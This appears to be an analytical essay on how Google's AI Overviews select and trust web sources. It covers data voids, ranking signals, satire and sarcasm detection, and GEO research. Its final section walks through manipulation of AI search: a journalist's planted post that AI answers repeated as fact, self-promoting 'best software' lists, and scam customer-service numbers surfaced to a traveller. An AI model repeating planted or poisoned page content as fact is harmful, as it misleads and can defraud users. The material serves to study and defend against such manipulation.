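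The loss also depends on how much better a correct summary is than the links below it. Google reports that people are more satisfied with search results that include AI Overviews. A randomised field experiment by Agarwal and Sen, which Xu and colleagues cite, found no improvement in satisfaction and a 38% fall in clicks on ordinary results. If the experiment is right, the benefit is small and the threshold should be higher. However, satisfaction is a crude measure, because people can be satisfied with a wrong answer.

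For some searches, a better summary would be better than none. The best answer for someone who asks about the badger phrase is a sentence explaining that the saying doesn't seem to exist, perhaps with a guess at what the speaker meant. Without a summary, that person has to work it out from the links. In a data void, those links lead to the same poor pages that the summary would have drawn on, and Golebiewski and boyd argue that removing bad pages won't fix this unless someone publishes good ones.

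## Judging whether a page is reliable enough to use

If a search does get a summary, the system needs pages worth summarising. Google can't check every statement on every page against the facts, so it relies mostly on signals, which are measurable properties that tend to go with reliability but don't guarantee it, even when a page has all of them.

### Links, reputation and the quality score

The best-known signal is PageRank, which treats a link from one page to another as a kind of recommendation. The US government's antitrust case against Google revealed some of how Google uses PageRank now. According to a Department of Justice exhibit, Google engineer HJ Kim described it as a single signal that measures a page's distance from a known good source and feeds into a broader quality score. For example, if Google trusts a university's website, and the university links to a plant clinic that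 links to a gardener's blog, the blog is two links away from the trusted source.

Kim also said that the quality score is largely static and depends mainly on the site, not on the query. Using it should take little computation during a search, because Google can calculate it beforehand. But Kim thought outsiders could easily reverse engineer the score because it is largely static and mostly independent of the query.

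The judge in the case, Amit Mehta, described a more mixed system. The marketing news site PPC Land reported from the ruling that PageRank is only one element of the quality score and that other signals come from the webpage itself. The two accounts are compatible if the score gives more weight to the site than to the page. Search Engine Roundtable warned that statements in the court papers may not describe Google Search today, and that some came from people outside Google.

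Links reflect attention as much as trust. A news site that links to a page to mock it still adds to that page's link count, unless it marks the link for search engines to ignore.

### What Google's human raters do

Google also hires search quality raters to judge pages by hand. They follow Google's *General Guidelines* (2025) to rate each page on a scale from Lowest to Highest. A page gets the lowest rating if its purpose is harmful or deceptive, or if it is likely to hurt people. Otherwise the rating depends on how well the page achieves its purpose.

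Raters consider four qualities, which Google abbreviates to E-E-A-T:

- Experience is first-hand knowledge, such as having used the product under review.
- Expertise is skill in the subject. An electrician has it for advice on rewiring a house, and an enthusiast for antique homes may not.
- Authoritativeness means being the place people go for something, as the government's passport page is for renewing a passport.
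- Trust is the extent to which a page is accurate, honest, safe and reliable.

Trust matters most. Google gives the example of a financial scam, which is untrustworthy however experienced the scammer is. Raters must also look for independent opinions of a site, since its own "About us" page will usually be flattering.

The standard is stricter for "Your Money or Your Life" topics, where bad information could seriously damage someone's health, finances or safety, or society at large. Tsunami evacuation routes clearly qualify, music award winners don't, and how often to replace a toothbrush falls in between. In doubtful cases, a rater asks whether a careful person would consult an expert or be happy to ask a friend. On topics that clearly qualify, informational pages must be accurate and agree with well-established expert opinion.

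Google uses the ratings to measure how well Search is working and to collect examples of helpful and unhelpful results, but no single rating can move a page up or down the results. Google explains in an overview of the programme that raters also compare the current results with those from a proposed change, often side by side. John Mueller of Google wrote in May 2026 that the guidelines are "not a guide for search ranking". Search Engine Roundtable replied that they are still a guide to the pages Google wants to rank, which seems right.

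Human raters' scores influence Google's ranking indirectly. According to trial testimony reported by PPC Land, Google built a ranking model called RankEmbed from 70 days of search logs and those scores. A single low rating should not lower a page's rank, but thousands of ratings can train a model to rank some kinds of page higher.

Even a system that copied the judgement of Google's raters perfectly would be an odd way to choose sources, because raters assess a page by how well it serves its own purpose. Google's examples of High-rated pages include a funny article on a well-known satirical website, so The Onion's article about eating rocks might deserve a High rating too.

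The page quality rating also ignores the query. In an example from Google's guidelines, a search for the number of octaves on a guitar returns the number on a piano. The linked piano page earns a respectable quality rating, but the result fails completely on a separate scale for meeting the searcher's needs. Google added examples for AI Overviews to the guidelines in September 2025 but told Search Engine Land that the update was minor (*Google updates search quality raters guidelines*).

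### Relevance is easier to measure than truth

RankEmbed shows why a false page can look like an excellent match. An exhibit from the Department of Justice describes it as a dual encoder, a model that converts both the query and the page into lists of numbers. The system then scores the match by multiplying the numbers in pairs and adding the results:

score = *q*₁*d*₁ + *q*₂*d*₂ + … + *q*ₙ*d*ₙ,

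where *q* is the query's list and *d* is the page's.

A simplified list might have just three numbers, standing for rocks, eating and quantity. (Real lists are much longer, and their numbers rarely have such clear meanings.) The query "how many rocks should i eat" might become (0.6, 0.6, 0.5). A joke page that recommends one small rock a day would get almost the same list and score about 0.97. A hospital's page about swallowed objects might be (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) and score 0.59. The joke page would rank well above the hospital's, because the score doesn't depend on whether geologists really recommend eating rocks.

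Google's version uses other signals besides meaning, so it may capture some information about quality. But the same exhibit describes RankEmbed as very fast and good on common queries, and sometimes poor on rare ones. Data voids are also most likely on rare queries.

AI Overviews may depend on this kind of matching more than ordinary results do. Search Engine Journal quoted a passage from the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) about FastSearch, a system based on RankEmbed that Google uses to ground its Gemini models. FastSearch is quicker than full Search because it retrieves fewer documents, but its results are lower in quality. Search Engine Journal concluded that AI Overviews use FastSearch, which is plausible, but the quoted passage doesn't prove it. The passage mentions Gemini models, not AI Overviews, and Google says AI Overviews start from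 the ranked results for the query.

Checking whether a page's claims are true requires evidence from outside the page. In one of the guidelines' examples, a result gives a customer service number for Air Canada, and the rater has to look up the real number on the airline's website. This works well because an airline is the obvious authority on its own phone number, but few questions about gardening or back pain have a page with that kind of authority.

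The model that writes the summary could make up for some of this if it gave more weight to credible text. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024) tested what sways a model when documents disagree. It paired disputed questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, with real web pages that led to conflicting answers. It looked for page features that correlated with the model finding a page convincing, and tested changes such as adding scientific references. A page's relevance to the question mattered considerably more than its style.

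Ignoring style isn't entirely a fault, since anyone can add references to a bad page. Relying on relevance is more worrying. A page reaches the model largely because it closely matches the search, and the model then accepts its claims for much the same reason, so these two checks protect much less than two independent ones would.

A later experiment, *From Evidence to Belief* (2025), measured how different kinds of evidence changed models' confidence in their answers. It varied the credibility of the source, and the detail and age of the evidence. When the evidence led directly to the right answer, the models were confident and well calibrated. Conflicting evidence tended to lower their confidence, but the change wasn't statistically significant.

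It is hard to say whether that result is good or bad. The conflicting evidence contradicted the right answer, so a model that stayed confident was partly resisting a bad document. The same behavior would be harmful if the model had started with a wrong answer and the new document corrected it.

Both experiments are older than the Gemini model that Google now uses for the hardest AI Overview questions, and neither shows whether newer models weigh credibility better. A direct test would give a current model the same paragraph many times, changing only its apparent source from a hospital to an anonymous forum user, and count how often the answer changed. Some of the paragraphs should be false, because accepting false claims whenever they appear to come from a hospital would not be an improvement.

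### Good sites with bad pages

Reputation usually describes a whole site, so an individual page or sentence on a reputable site can still be wrong. Google warns raters that government and university websites can have harmful pages and tells them to check each page. The guidelines are similarly cautious about Wikipedia, which has a good general reputation although no person or organisation vouches for its individual articles.

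Reputation also varies by subject. A site may be popular for funny videos but untrustworthy about money. Google lets raters treat a major section of a site, such as Yahoo Finance, as a separate website. The same approach would help with the student newspaper whose comedy section supplied a medical claim in 2024, provided the system could distinguish that section from the news.

A site's high average reliability can also mislead, because searches don't pick pages at random. Suppose 99.9% of a trusted site's 100,000 pages are sound. The other 100 rarely matter, because most searches lead elsewhere on the site. But unusual questions tend to lead to unusual pages, and if someone asks about the exact subject of a bad page, that page may be the best match on the site. The chance that the retrieved page is bad could then be far higher than 0.1%.

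Judging pages by site reputation can also undervalue useful ones. One of Google's examples of a High-quality page is a fish and chip restaurant's website, which is the authority on the restaurant, though few people will have written about it. Google tells its raters that a small site's lack of reputation is not a sign of low quality, but an automatic system that relies on links and fame may still underrate such sites.

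### Forums and the Reddit deal

Forums are user-generated content, so nobody edits a post before it appears, but they are also where people describe things they have done. Google's guidelines give a High rating to a discussion of how well a robot vacuum deals with pet hair, and to a forum where experienced members help people spot fake designer handbags. A page on which relatives describe how long someone lived after a cancer diagnosis gets the highest rating, even though the subject is medical and the writers aren't doctors.

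Another question-and-answer page in the guidelines, about chest pain and smoking, gets the lowest rating. One reply recommends switching from cigarettes to marijuana, and another suggests it's fine to keep smoking and treat the pain with aspirin.

Google distinguishes experience from expert advice. People going through treatment for liver cancer are a good source on how they cope with it, but a doctor should explain the treatment options and their effect on life expectancy. The distinction is sensible, but a single forum thread can easily contain both, since someone describing a difficult week may also recommend a dose.

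Forums protect against bad answers mainly by letting other people correct them. The AI Overview about pizza used a joke about glue from a forum thread but omitted the rest of the thread, including the sensible comment at the top. Rating the thread as a whole would not have prevented this, since a good thread can contain a terrible comment. A better filter would judge each comment together with its replies and votes.

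Banning forums would have stopped the glue answer, but it would also remove posts by the robot vacuum owners and the handbag experts, whose knowledge may not be written down anywhere else. In May 2026, Google instead announced in *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search* (Budaraju, 2026) that AI responses would preview public discussions and social media posts, with a name, handle or community beside the link. For example, a search about photographing the northern lights might show a photography forum's advice on exposure times.

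Labels like these should help. "A Reddit user suggests adding glue" is much easier to dismiss than a plain instruction to add it. The labels help less when the advice sounds reasonable, because a reader who has never heard of the forum can't tell whether its members know the subject.

Google's commercial relationship with Reddit makes its use of forums look less neutral. 404 Media, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Google’s A.I. Answers Said to Put Glue in Pizza*, reported that their licensing deal cost $60 million a year and joked that the glue advice was what Google had bought. The claim that the deal put the advice in the summary is a fairly weak inference, because the thread was public and an ordinary crawler could have collected it without payment.

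The deal could still affect AI Overviews in other ways, such as by giving Google newer or more complete posts. By 25 July 2024, Reddit was blocking Bing and other search engines but not Google, according to a headline on Search Engine Roundtable, so a search engine could lose access to Reddit. None of this shows that Google ranks Reddit higher in return for the licence. Testing that would require comparing how often Google cited Reddit before and after the deal, with similar forums that had no deal as a control. Even then, a change in what searchers wanted could produce the same pattern.

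### Pages that few people would have opened

People looking at ordinary search results filter out some of them without thinking. They skip odd titles, unfamiliar sites and most of page two. An AI Overview can use a page that nobody would have clicked and present that page's contents in the same confident prose as everything else.

Query fan-out makes this more likely. Budaraju describes it as a way to go deeper into the web to find the most relevant sites. Searchers often need this, since the best page on an obscure lawn disease may belong to a small growers' association. But a page with few visitors usually has few links and little reputation, so the signals are based on less evidence. RankEmbed was trained partly on search logs, which presumably contain little about pages that people rarely see.

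Using more pages also raises the chance of an error. If each page independently has a 2% chance of containing a serious error, the chance that at least one does is 18% with ten pages and 55% with forty. The extra pages can help only if the system compares them, in which case a lone error should stand out against 39 pages that disagree with it.

### A filter that looks better than it is

Suppose Google had a filter that caught 95% of bad passages and wrongly rejected only 5% of good ones. (These figures are invented, and generous.) Its performance would depend heavily on what went into it:

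| Bad passages among 10,000 | Bad ones that survive | Good ones lost | Bad share of what survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (1%) | 5 | 495 | 0.05% |
| 2,000 (20%) | 100 | 400 | 1.3% |
| 8,000 (80%) | 400 | 100 | 17.4% |

The first row is like an ordinary search about a popular subject, and the last is like a data void. In both, the filter lets through 5% of the bad passages and 95% of the good ones, which divides the odds that a passage is bad by 19. In the first row, odds of 1 to 99 become 1 to 1,881. In the last, odds of 4 to 1 become 4 to 19, so about one surviving passage in six is still bad.

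A summary normally uses several passages. If it draws five at random from the surviving passages, the chance that at least one is bad is about 62% in the last row and about 0.3% in the first.

The average would not show this. If 99 of 100 searches were ordinary and one was a void, and each had 100 passages, fewer than 0.1% of the passages left after filtering would be bad. That looks excellent, but the one void would account for about 45% of the bad passages. A company that tested the filter on a random sample of searches might well never include a void.

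To reduce the share of bad passages it lets through in the void to 1% while keeping 95% of good ones, the filter would have to catch about 99.8% of the bad ones. It would probably catch less than its usual 95%, because the clues it relies on, such as links and agreement with other pages, are scarce in a void.

### What each remedy costs

The simplest remedy is a list of approved sources. Google could restrict medical summaries to hospitals, health agencies and medical journals, which would keep out anonymous posts and most pranks. But someone has to choose the sources and defend the choice to every publisher left out. A list would also exclude a restaurant's own website, which gives its opening hours, and forums where people can recognise a fake handbag. It would still have let through the scholarly chapter behind the false claim about Barack Obama. A list makes most sense for narrow subjects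 with a few recognised authorities, such as tax forms or the safe dose of a common medicine.

Site scores cover far more of the web and need little computation during a search, because Google can calculate them in advance. They are less rigid than a list, since a very relevant page on a small site can make up for the site's modest score. However, good and bad pages on the same site start with much the same score. A static score is also slow to reflect a change of ownership or a drop in standards, and a new site may wait a long time for the score it deserves.

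To cross-check a claim, the system would look for the same advice on a second, unrelated page before repeating it. In the void from the table, where 17.4% of the surviving passages are bad, two passages picked independently would both be bad only about 3% of the time. If the second passage is a copy of the first, the risk stays at 17.4%. The system would have counted ResFrac's page and The Onion's article as two sources for the advice about rocks unless it recognised the shared text.

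Agreement among sources is weaker evidence when many people believe the same wrong thing. Google acknowledges a similar problem in AI Mode, whose answers may reflect an imbalance if most of the web takes one view. Cross-checking also takes more time and retrieval, which conflicts with the purpose of a fast system that fetches fewer documents.

The most awkward drawback of requiring a second source is the loss of original information. Google encourages website owners to publish things that nobody else has, such as an article titled "Why We Waived the Inspection & Saved Money". The rule would exclude the experience that made the article worth reading. The system could keep such a page by presenting it as one person's account and requiring a second source only for statements of general fact.

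Setting stricter rules for certain topics confines the extra loss of good passages to the searches where it is easiest to justify. Suppose a stricter filter setting caught 99% of bad passages but rejected 30% of good ones. In the void, the share of bad passages among those that got through would fall from 17.4% to 5.4%. In the ordinary search, the stricter setting would reject another 2,475 good passages to remove four more bad ones. That might be reasonable for a question about chemotherapy, but not for one about a pop star.

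The system has to recognise the topic first, and advice on a low-risk topic can still be dangerous. A search about cheese sliding off pizza counts as low-risk under Google's own test, because most people would happily ask a friend about it. A rule for health and money probably wouldn't have applied to the answer that recommended glue. Google's raters also give the lowest rating to any page that encourages unsafe behaviour, such as consuming household cleaning products, whatever its subject. An automatic version would check what someone following the advice would do, and would apply the strict standard whenever a recipe included something that isn't food.

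## Recognising satire, sarcasm and misread passages

A reliable publisher may also publish satire, which is unsuitable to quote as fact. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, includes an example from Radio France, a reliable broadcaster that also makes comedy. In June 2025 Radio France asked Google's Gemini assistant whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, and told it to use Radio France material. Gemini relied heavily on "Charline Explodes the Facts", a satirical radio segment, and repeated a lewd joke about Musk's right arm as part of a serious answer. The Gemini assistant is a separate product from AI Overviews, but both need to distinguish satire from factual reporting.

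### Clues that disappear before the model reads the page

People rarely recognise a joke from its words alone. They also use clues such as the publisher's reputation, a comedy banner, a ridiculous photograph or other readers laughing in the comments. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* notes that people use visual features to judge a source. Its experiment left those features out because most leading models at the time read only text.

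A search system can lose many of these clues while preparing a page. It may cut the page into passages and give the model only the one that best matches the query, or it may reduce the page to plain text. Another site may also have copied the page before the system found it.

| Clue | After cutting into passages | After copying to another site | After conversion to plain text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher's name | Lost unless the system attaches it | Replaced by the copier's name | Usually survives |
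| Photographs, banners and layout | Lost | Usually replaced | Lost |
| Replies and votes | Usually lost | Lost | Replies may survive |
| Date, such as 1 April | Often lost | May change | Usually survives |
| Absurd content | Lost if the passage is a tame one | Survives | Survives |

Shortening a satirical text can remove the joke. In 2024 GeekWire reported that AI Overviews about Mount Rainier, a volcano near Seattle, were using a story from The Needling, a local satire site. According to its headline, geologists had found that the volcano "Will Not Erupt During Your Lifetime, with Possible Exception of Very End". Without the last six words, the headline reads as an ordinary, reassuring forecast.

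On April Fools' Day 2020, Ben Black, who runs a community news site in the Welsh town of Cwmbran, published an invented story that Guinness World Records had recognised the town for having the most roundabouts per square kilometre. He marked it as a prank that afternoon, but by the next day a larger news site had copied it without his permission, and he couldn't get the copy taken down. The BBC's *'Google AI presented my April Fools' story as real news'* reports that five years later he found an AI Overview repeating the claim above a driving site's version of the story.

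### How well models recognise a joke

The best current models understand obvious satire. In *Unreliable Narrator Framing as a Cost-effective Mechanism for Satire Explanation*, Gupta, Liu and Joshi (2026) gave two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 a hundred articles from the Betoota Advocate, an Australian counterpart of The Onion. The models had to identify the real event, person or trend each article was mocking and explain how the joke worked. With an ordinary prompt, they averaged 4.08 and 4.48 out of 5 for identifying the target, and 4.91 and 4.98 for the explanation.

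Another model marked the answers, and the prompt told the models being tested that the articles were satire. A model writing a search summary has to recognise satire without being told. Still, a model that can explain these articles so well would probably recognise the full Onion article about eating rocks as satire.

Smaller models are much weaker. Gupta and colleagues also tested four small open models, and about half of the models' answers got the lowest mark for identifying the target. These models often restated the article's invented people and events as fact, the same mistake Google's system made in 2024. This matters if a search engine uses small models to save money on routine questions.

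Shorter extracts are also harder. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Detecting Satirical Code-Mixed Sentences* (Smădu, Buhnila and colleagues, 2026) tested models on single sentences from Romanian news and satire sites, with the names of people, places and organisations removed. The scores are macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on satirical and factual sentences. Perfect sorting scores 100, and random guessing scores about 50. GPT-5 mini scored 71.3 and the newer GPT-6 Luna 68.1. The best result, 78.3, came from Gemma 4 31B, an open Google model, after extra training on the task.

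When Smădu and colleagues mixed words from other languages into the sentences, GPT-5 mini wrongly classed 26–30% of the factual ones as satire. A filter that discarded every sentence the model flagged would therefore lose more than a quarter of the factual sentences. People would make mistakes on this test too, because satire contains many plain sentences and real news can be absurd.

Deadpan humour, The Onion's usual style, gives readers the fewest clues that it is a joke. *Sarc7* (2025) sorted sarcasm into seven types and listed the most common mistake models made with each. When GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen 2.5 misjudged a deadpan remark, they most often classed it as not sarcastic. Those models are now old, and the list doesn't show how often they made these mistakes.

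### Sarcasm in retrieved documents

Classifying a text as a joke is a different task from answering a question when some of the retrieved pages are jokes. Reichman, Avsian and colleagues (2024), in *Emotional RAG LLMs*, built an early test of the second task. They took questions from Natural Questions, a standard test set, and retrieved Wikipedia passages for each. Language models then wrote two sarcastic versions of the passages. One kept the facts. For the other, a model first changed the facts, including any answer the passage contained, and then added the sarcasm.

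In one condition, every passage was sarcastic but true. In another, the researchers placed false sarcastic passages just before the first two correct ones, and replaced some irrelevant passages with sarcastic versions. In a third, they added the false passages to the whole collection and used whichever passages the retrieval system returned.

In one attempted fix, they prompted the model to consider the writer's intent and tagged each passage using a separate sarcasm detector. In another, they added a step in which a trained model rewrote every passage in a neutral tone. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, and its last three columns use the second condition.

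| Model | Ordinary passages | All sarcastic, all true | False sarcastic passages added | With prompt and tags | With neutral rewriting too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 45.6 | 45.4 | 41.4 | 48.2 | 45.1 |
| Llama 2 70B | 50.9 | 48.9 | 45.0 | 42.7 | 47.2 |
| Mistral 8B | 46.3 | 46.3 | 40.4 | 41.0 | 40.4 |
| Mistral Large | 46.4 | 47.0 | 43.9 | 44.3 | 43.4 |

Sarcasm alone lowered scores by at most 2 points. Adding false sarcastic passages lowered them by 2.5 to 5.9 points, and by slightly less when the retrieval system chose the passages. These results include no comparison with false passages in a neutral tone, so much of the drop may have come from the wrong facts rather than the sarcasm.

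The repairs were inconsistent. The prompt and tags raised the smaller Llama model's score by nearly 7 points but lowered the larger one's. In a follow-up, *Reading with Intent*, Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025) tested neutral rewriting on Llama 2 and Qwen2 models that already had the prompt and tags. Rewriting raised accuracy by an average of 2.8 points when the sarcastic passages were true, but barely changed the average when some were false.

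That difference makes sense. Rewriting a sarcastic passage in a neutral tone helps when the passage is factually right, because the sarcasm is only a distraction. But sometimes the tone is the main sign that the writer doesn't mean it, and rewriting removes that sign. A neutral version of the Reddit joke about pizza would be a plain instruction to add glue, which is roughly what Google displayed.

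All of these models are several generations old, so the size of the drops is a poor guide to Gemini 4. The test passages were also artificial. Human raters gave the rewritten passages an average of 3.44 out of 5 for realism across all the emotions in the study. A better test today would use jokes that people really posted and give each model both the joke and a neutral version with the same false claim.

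### Misreading a page that isn't joking

A system can also misread a serious page. The New York Times reported two cases in April 2026, in an article that the Miami Herald also ran under the title *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*

In one case, someone asked what year the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame. According to the AI Overview, there was no record of his induction, but the overview linked to the organisation's website, which lists Ma among 165 inductees.

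Nobody outside Google knows which part of that website the model received, but a partial extract would explain the error. Showing that somebody is missing from a list requires the whole list. A model with 40 of the 165 names can't tell whether Ma is among the other 125. A simple safeguard would be to search the full page for the name before displaying any claim that there is no record.

The second case involved Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto. Late in 2025 he saw a story about a possible lawsuit over the death of the wrestler Hulk Hogan, and asked Google when Hogan had died. The answer was "There are no credible reports of Hulk Hogan being deceased." It appeared above a Daily Mail article headlined "Mystery Deepens Over Hulk Hogan's Death".

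There are at least three possible explanations. The system may not have given the model that article. The model may have relied on its training data, which could have ended while Hogan was alive. Or it may have treated the report as a celebrity death hoax, which would account for the word "credible". Comparing the summary with the headlines on the same results page would have revealed the conflict in all three cases, but it would also raise a false alarm whenever a hoax was circulating.

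Google wrongly rejected a true assumption in both questions. With the invented saying about licking a badger, it accepted a false one. Training a model to challenge doubtful questions should make it accept fewer false assumptions, but may well make it reject more true ones, as it did in the question about Hogan.

### What each remedy would stop and block

In May 2024, Google announced that it had limited satire and humour in AI Overviews and restricted user-generated content in answers that could offer misleading advice, but it didn't explain how. The roundabout story still appeared in AI Overviews ten months later.

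The table compares four possible remedies. The judgements are estimates, since nobody can rerun the 2024 system with a remedy added.

| Remedy | 2024 errors it would probably stop | 2024 errors it would probably miss | What it would wrongly block or demote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label known satire sites | Mount Rainier | Glue, rocks, the Muslim president, Andrew Jackson's degree | Questions about the satire itself |
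| Keep the author and site name with each passage | The student comedy column, possibly glue | Rocks, the Muslim president, Andrew Jackson's degree | Correct posts by unknown people |
| Ask whether the claim is plausible or dangerous | Glue, rocks, Andrew Jackson's degree, probably the Muslim president | CIA highlighters | Surprising facts and recent news |
| Require a second independent source | Glue, Andrew Jackson's degree, and rocks if the system recognises copies | Possibly the Muslim president | True claims that only one page reports |

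Labelling satire sites is easy, especially one like The Needling, which calls itself "Seattle's Only Real Fake News". But site labels would have missed the glue joke, which came from Reddit, and the rocks article, which a geology company had copied from The Onion. The system could also label pages that match the text of known satire, which would have caught the company's copy. Labelling the passage would be better than deleting the page, because people sometimes ask what The Onion wrote.

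Labelling passages with their sources helps only if the model uses the labels. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models pairs of conflicting facts about fictional people, places and things, and attributed each fact to an invented source. The models generally preferred facts attributed to governments over those from newspapers, and preferred both over facts from individuals and social media users. That preference might have led a model to discount the glue comment, but not the geology company's copy of the rocks article.

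*What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) tests whether models act on a source's track record. The researchers gave each model two conflicting reports and told it how often each source had been right before, then swapped the two records. GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 almost always identified the more reliable source, but the swap moved their choices by 100, 33 and 6 percentage points respectively. Adding an explicit rule about weighing evidence raised the effect by 39 and 47 points in two Qwen models, so a search engine should probably give the model instructions as well as source names.

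A check for plausibility or danger would have caught the most notorious answers, but it is weaker against jokes that sound harmless. The A.V. Club's *Google’s AI really is that stupid, feeds people answers from The Onion* describes an AI Overview that said the CIA's highlighters are black, an Onion joke from 2005. Such a check can also miss false reassurance. The Mount Rainier story contains no dangerous instruction, but someone living near the volcano could be worse off for believing it.

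The check would also reject some true claims. Doctors use maggots to clean wounds, and a model that filtered advice only by how odd it sounded might suppress a good medical page. News is harder still, because a model trained before an unexpected death would rate reports of it as implausible. The system should therefore look for more evidence when a claim seems implausible, and withhold the claim only if it finds none.

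A second source adds evidence only if it is independent. Schuster and colleagues found that showing models the same social media claim twice overturned their preference for a government source, even when both copies named the same user. Telling the models to ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough. Extra training, combined with a prompt about credibility, cut the effect in one small model by up to 79%.

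Zhang and colleagues also varied whether two agreeing reports came from separate observations or from the same one. This moved GPT-5.4's choices by 70 points and GPT-6 Sol's by less than one, almost the reverse of how they responded to track records. Search systems would be safer if they traced copies themselves and counted them as one source before the model saw them. That would have exposed the roundabout story, because its later versions all led back to Black.

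## Keeping out pages written to influence the summary

The Onion article about rocks and the Reddit comment about glue weren't written to get into Google's summaries, but some pages now are. People have long tried to trick search engines, and they have more to gain from a summary than from a list of links. Readers have to click on a dubious page in a list of ten links, and once they open it they can see who wrote it. When an AI Overview repeats the page's claim, readers get it in Google's own confident prose and may never learn that the whole answer came from one interested party. *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages* (Ticong, 2026) quotes Lily Ray, a search consultant, who called this a move towards a "one true answer" world.

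The links beside the summary do little to prevent this, because people rarely click them. Ray's *Why Calling Yourself the Best Could Be Helping Your Competitors Win* cites a 2025 Pew Research study in which people clicked a link inside an AI summary in 1% of visits.

### The hot-dog champion

In 2026 Ray told Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, that a post on someone's own website could be enough to change what AI tools tell other people. Germain tested this by publishing "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on his personal site, which gets little traffic. The post described an invented championship in South Dakota and ranked him first, ahead of some real reporters who had given permission and others he had made up. He gives his account in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*.

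A day later Germain asked Google for the best hot-dog-eating tech journalists. The AI Overview put him at the top of a list of about six and cited his win in South Dakota, according to the New York Times article in the Miami Herald. ChatGPT also repeated the claim. Germain wrote a second post about traffic police who were brilliant at hula-hooping, and the host of the Scientific American podcast searched for them during the interview. Google's summary named two of the imaginary officers, so the trick didn't depend on Germain's computer or account.

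Google replied that its AI features use the same protections that keep most spam out of its search results, and that most of these examples are "unrealistic searches that people wouldn't actually do".

That description fits the hot-dog query. Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* noted that search interest in the subject was a flat line, so Germain had created a data void and filled it himself. His test shows that Google's system could repeat a man's praise of himself as fact without a second source, but not that one post could change the answer to a popular question.

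Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider tried to fool an AI tool (Germain couldn't remember which) by publishing a post that gave her a later title, but the tool still named Germain as champion. He thought the most likely reason was that his BBC article and several blogs had repeated the story by then. The BBC article said the story was false, so if he is right, the tool treated an article debunking the claim as support for it.

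### Searches with money behind them

Companies have a much stronger motive to influence the summaries than Germain did. Many now publish "best software" lists that rank their own product first. To measure how AI Overviews treat these lists, Ray collected Google's answers to 100 searches of the form "best [category] software" on three dates between April and June 2026. Eighty of the searches produced an AI Overview. The answers cited 323 of the self-promoting lists in total, but in 224 cases (69%) the summary didn't recommend the company that had written the list.

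One search was for the best learning management system (software for running courses online) for selling courses. The AI Overview repeatedly cited Oasis LMS. Oasis had ranked itself first in its own list, but the summary recommended four competitors from that list instead.

Ray concluded that Google has separated the pages it cites from the brands it recommends, and that a small company's list may count in favor of its rivals. Her data fit the first conclusion well, but the second is less certain because the recommended brands were mostly famous ones that Google might have named anyway. For the same reason, the other 31% of cases don't necessarily show that self-promotion worked. Comparing answers from before and after a company published its list, and over the same period for similar companies that published none, would help separate the effect of the list from that of fame.

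Google's defence works better for searches about a crowded software market than for searches about hot dogs. But the software searches are ordinary ones, and the summaries still relied on biased pages for evidence. Germain also found more serious examples, including a summary that drew on a company's fake study of its own medical product.

False customer-service numbers are the clearest case of harm. BABL AI's *Google AI Search Surfaces Scam Number, Dupes Traveler in Cruise Booking Fraud* summarises a Washington Post report about Alex Rivlin, who searched Google for Royal Caribbean's number before a cruise and called the one in the AI Overview. The representative was convincing and knew about shuttle services and fees. Rivlin gave his card details and agreed to pay $768 before discovering that the charges were bogus.

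Post reporters and an analyst found the same phone number listed for Disney and Princess cruises in Google and ChatGPT, according to TechSpot's *New scam uses Google AI search results to trick travelers*. Google removed the examples the Post flagged and promised broader improvements for "rarer queries like these".

Looking up a cruise line's phone number is a realistic search. According to the Post's report in the AI Incident Database, Rivlin turned to Google after trying the company's app. Google has long known about fake support numbers in ordinary search results, according to the same report. The AI Overview made this old fraud easier to fall for, because Rivlin could call the number without seeing the website that had supplied it.

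### Generative engine optimization

Self-promoting lists are one form of generative engine optimization (GEO), the practice of writing or changing web pages so that AI answers cite them. Much of GEO is harmless. For example, if a clinic adds sources for its statistics, AI answers may cite it more often, and the sources also help its readers.

Aggarwal and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "generative engine optimization" in *GEO*. They rewrote pages in several ways, such as adding citations and statistics, and found that the best methods raised a page's visibility in generated answers by up to 40%. The effect varied with the subject. They also reported promising results on a commercial AI search engine, but the models of 2023 are now outdated.

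Pages partly compete for visibility, so a 40% gain for one page can disappear if others make the same change. If five pages each supply 20% of an answer and one gains 40%, its share rises to 28% and the other four fall to 18% each. If all five make the change and benefit equally, each share returns to 20%.

*What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025) describes AutoGEO, a newer method that works out what content a particular AI engine favors and rewrites pages to match. It beat earlier methods on three datasets without making the answers less useful. It also beat adversarial tactics, which suggests that someone with an honest page may not need tricks.

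These results are weaker evidence about live search than they seem. *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) points out that most GEO studies keep the set of retrieved pages fixed, so they measure only what happens once a page has reached the model. On Google, the page has to be retrieved first. If the page in the example above reached the model in one search out of twenty, its average share would rise from 1% to 1.4%. Rewriting the page might also make Google retrieve it more or less often.

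A page can also fail to be cited for reasons unrelated to its wording. *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) argues that earlier work neglected page structure, the way an engine extracts text, and the limit on how much text a model can take in. These factors may keep an improved paragraph from ever reaching the model.

Google tells website owners that many GEO "hacks" aren't effective and that they don't need to write in a special way for AI. Google would have good reason to discourage these hacks even if they worked. The best public evidence from live AI Overviews is still Germain's posts and Ray's counts. Influencing a summary seems easy when nobody else has written about the subject, and much less reliable when many people have.

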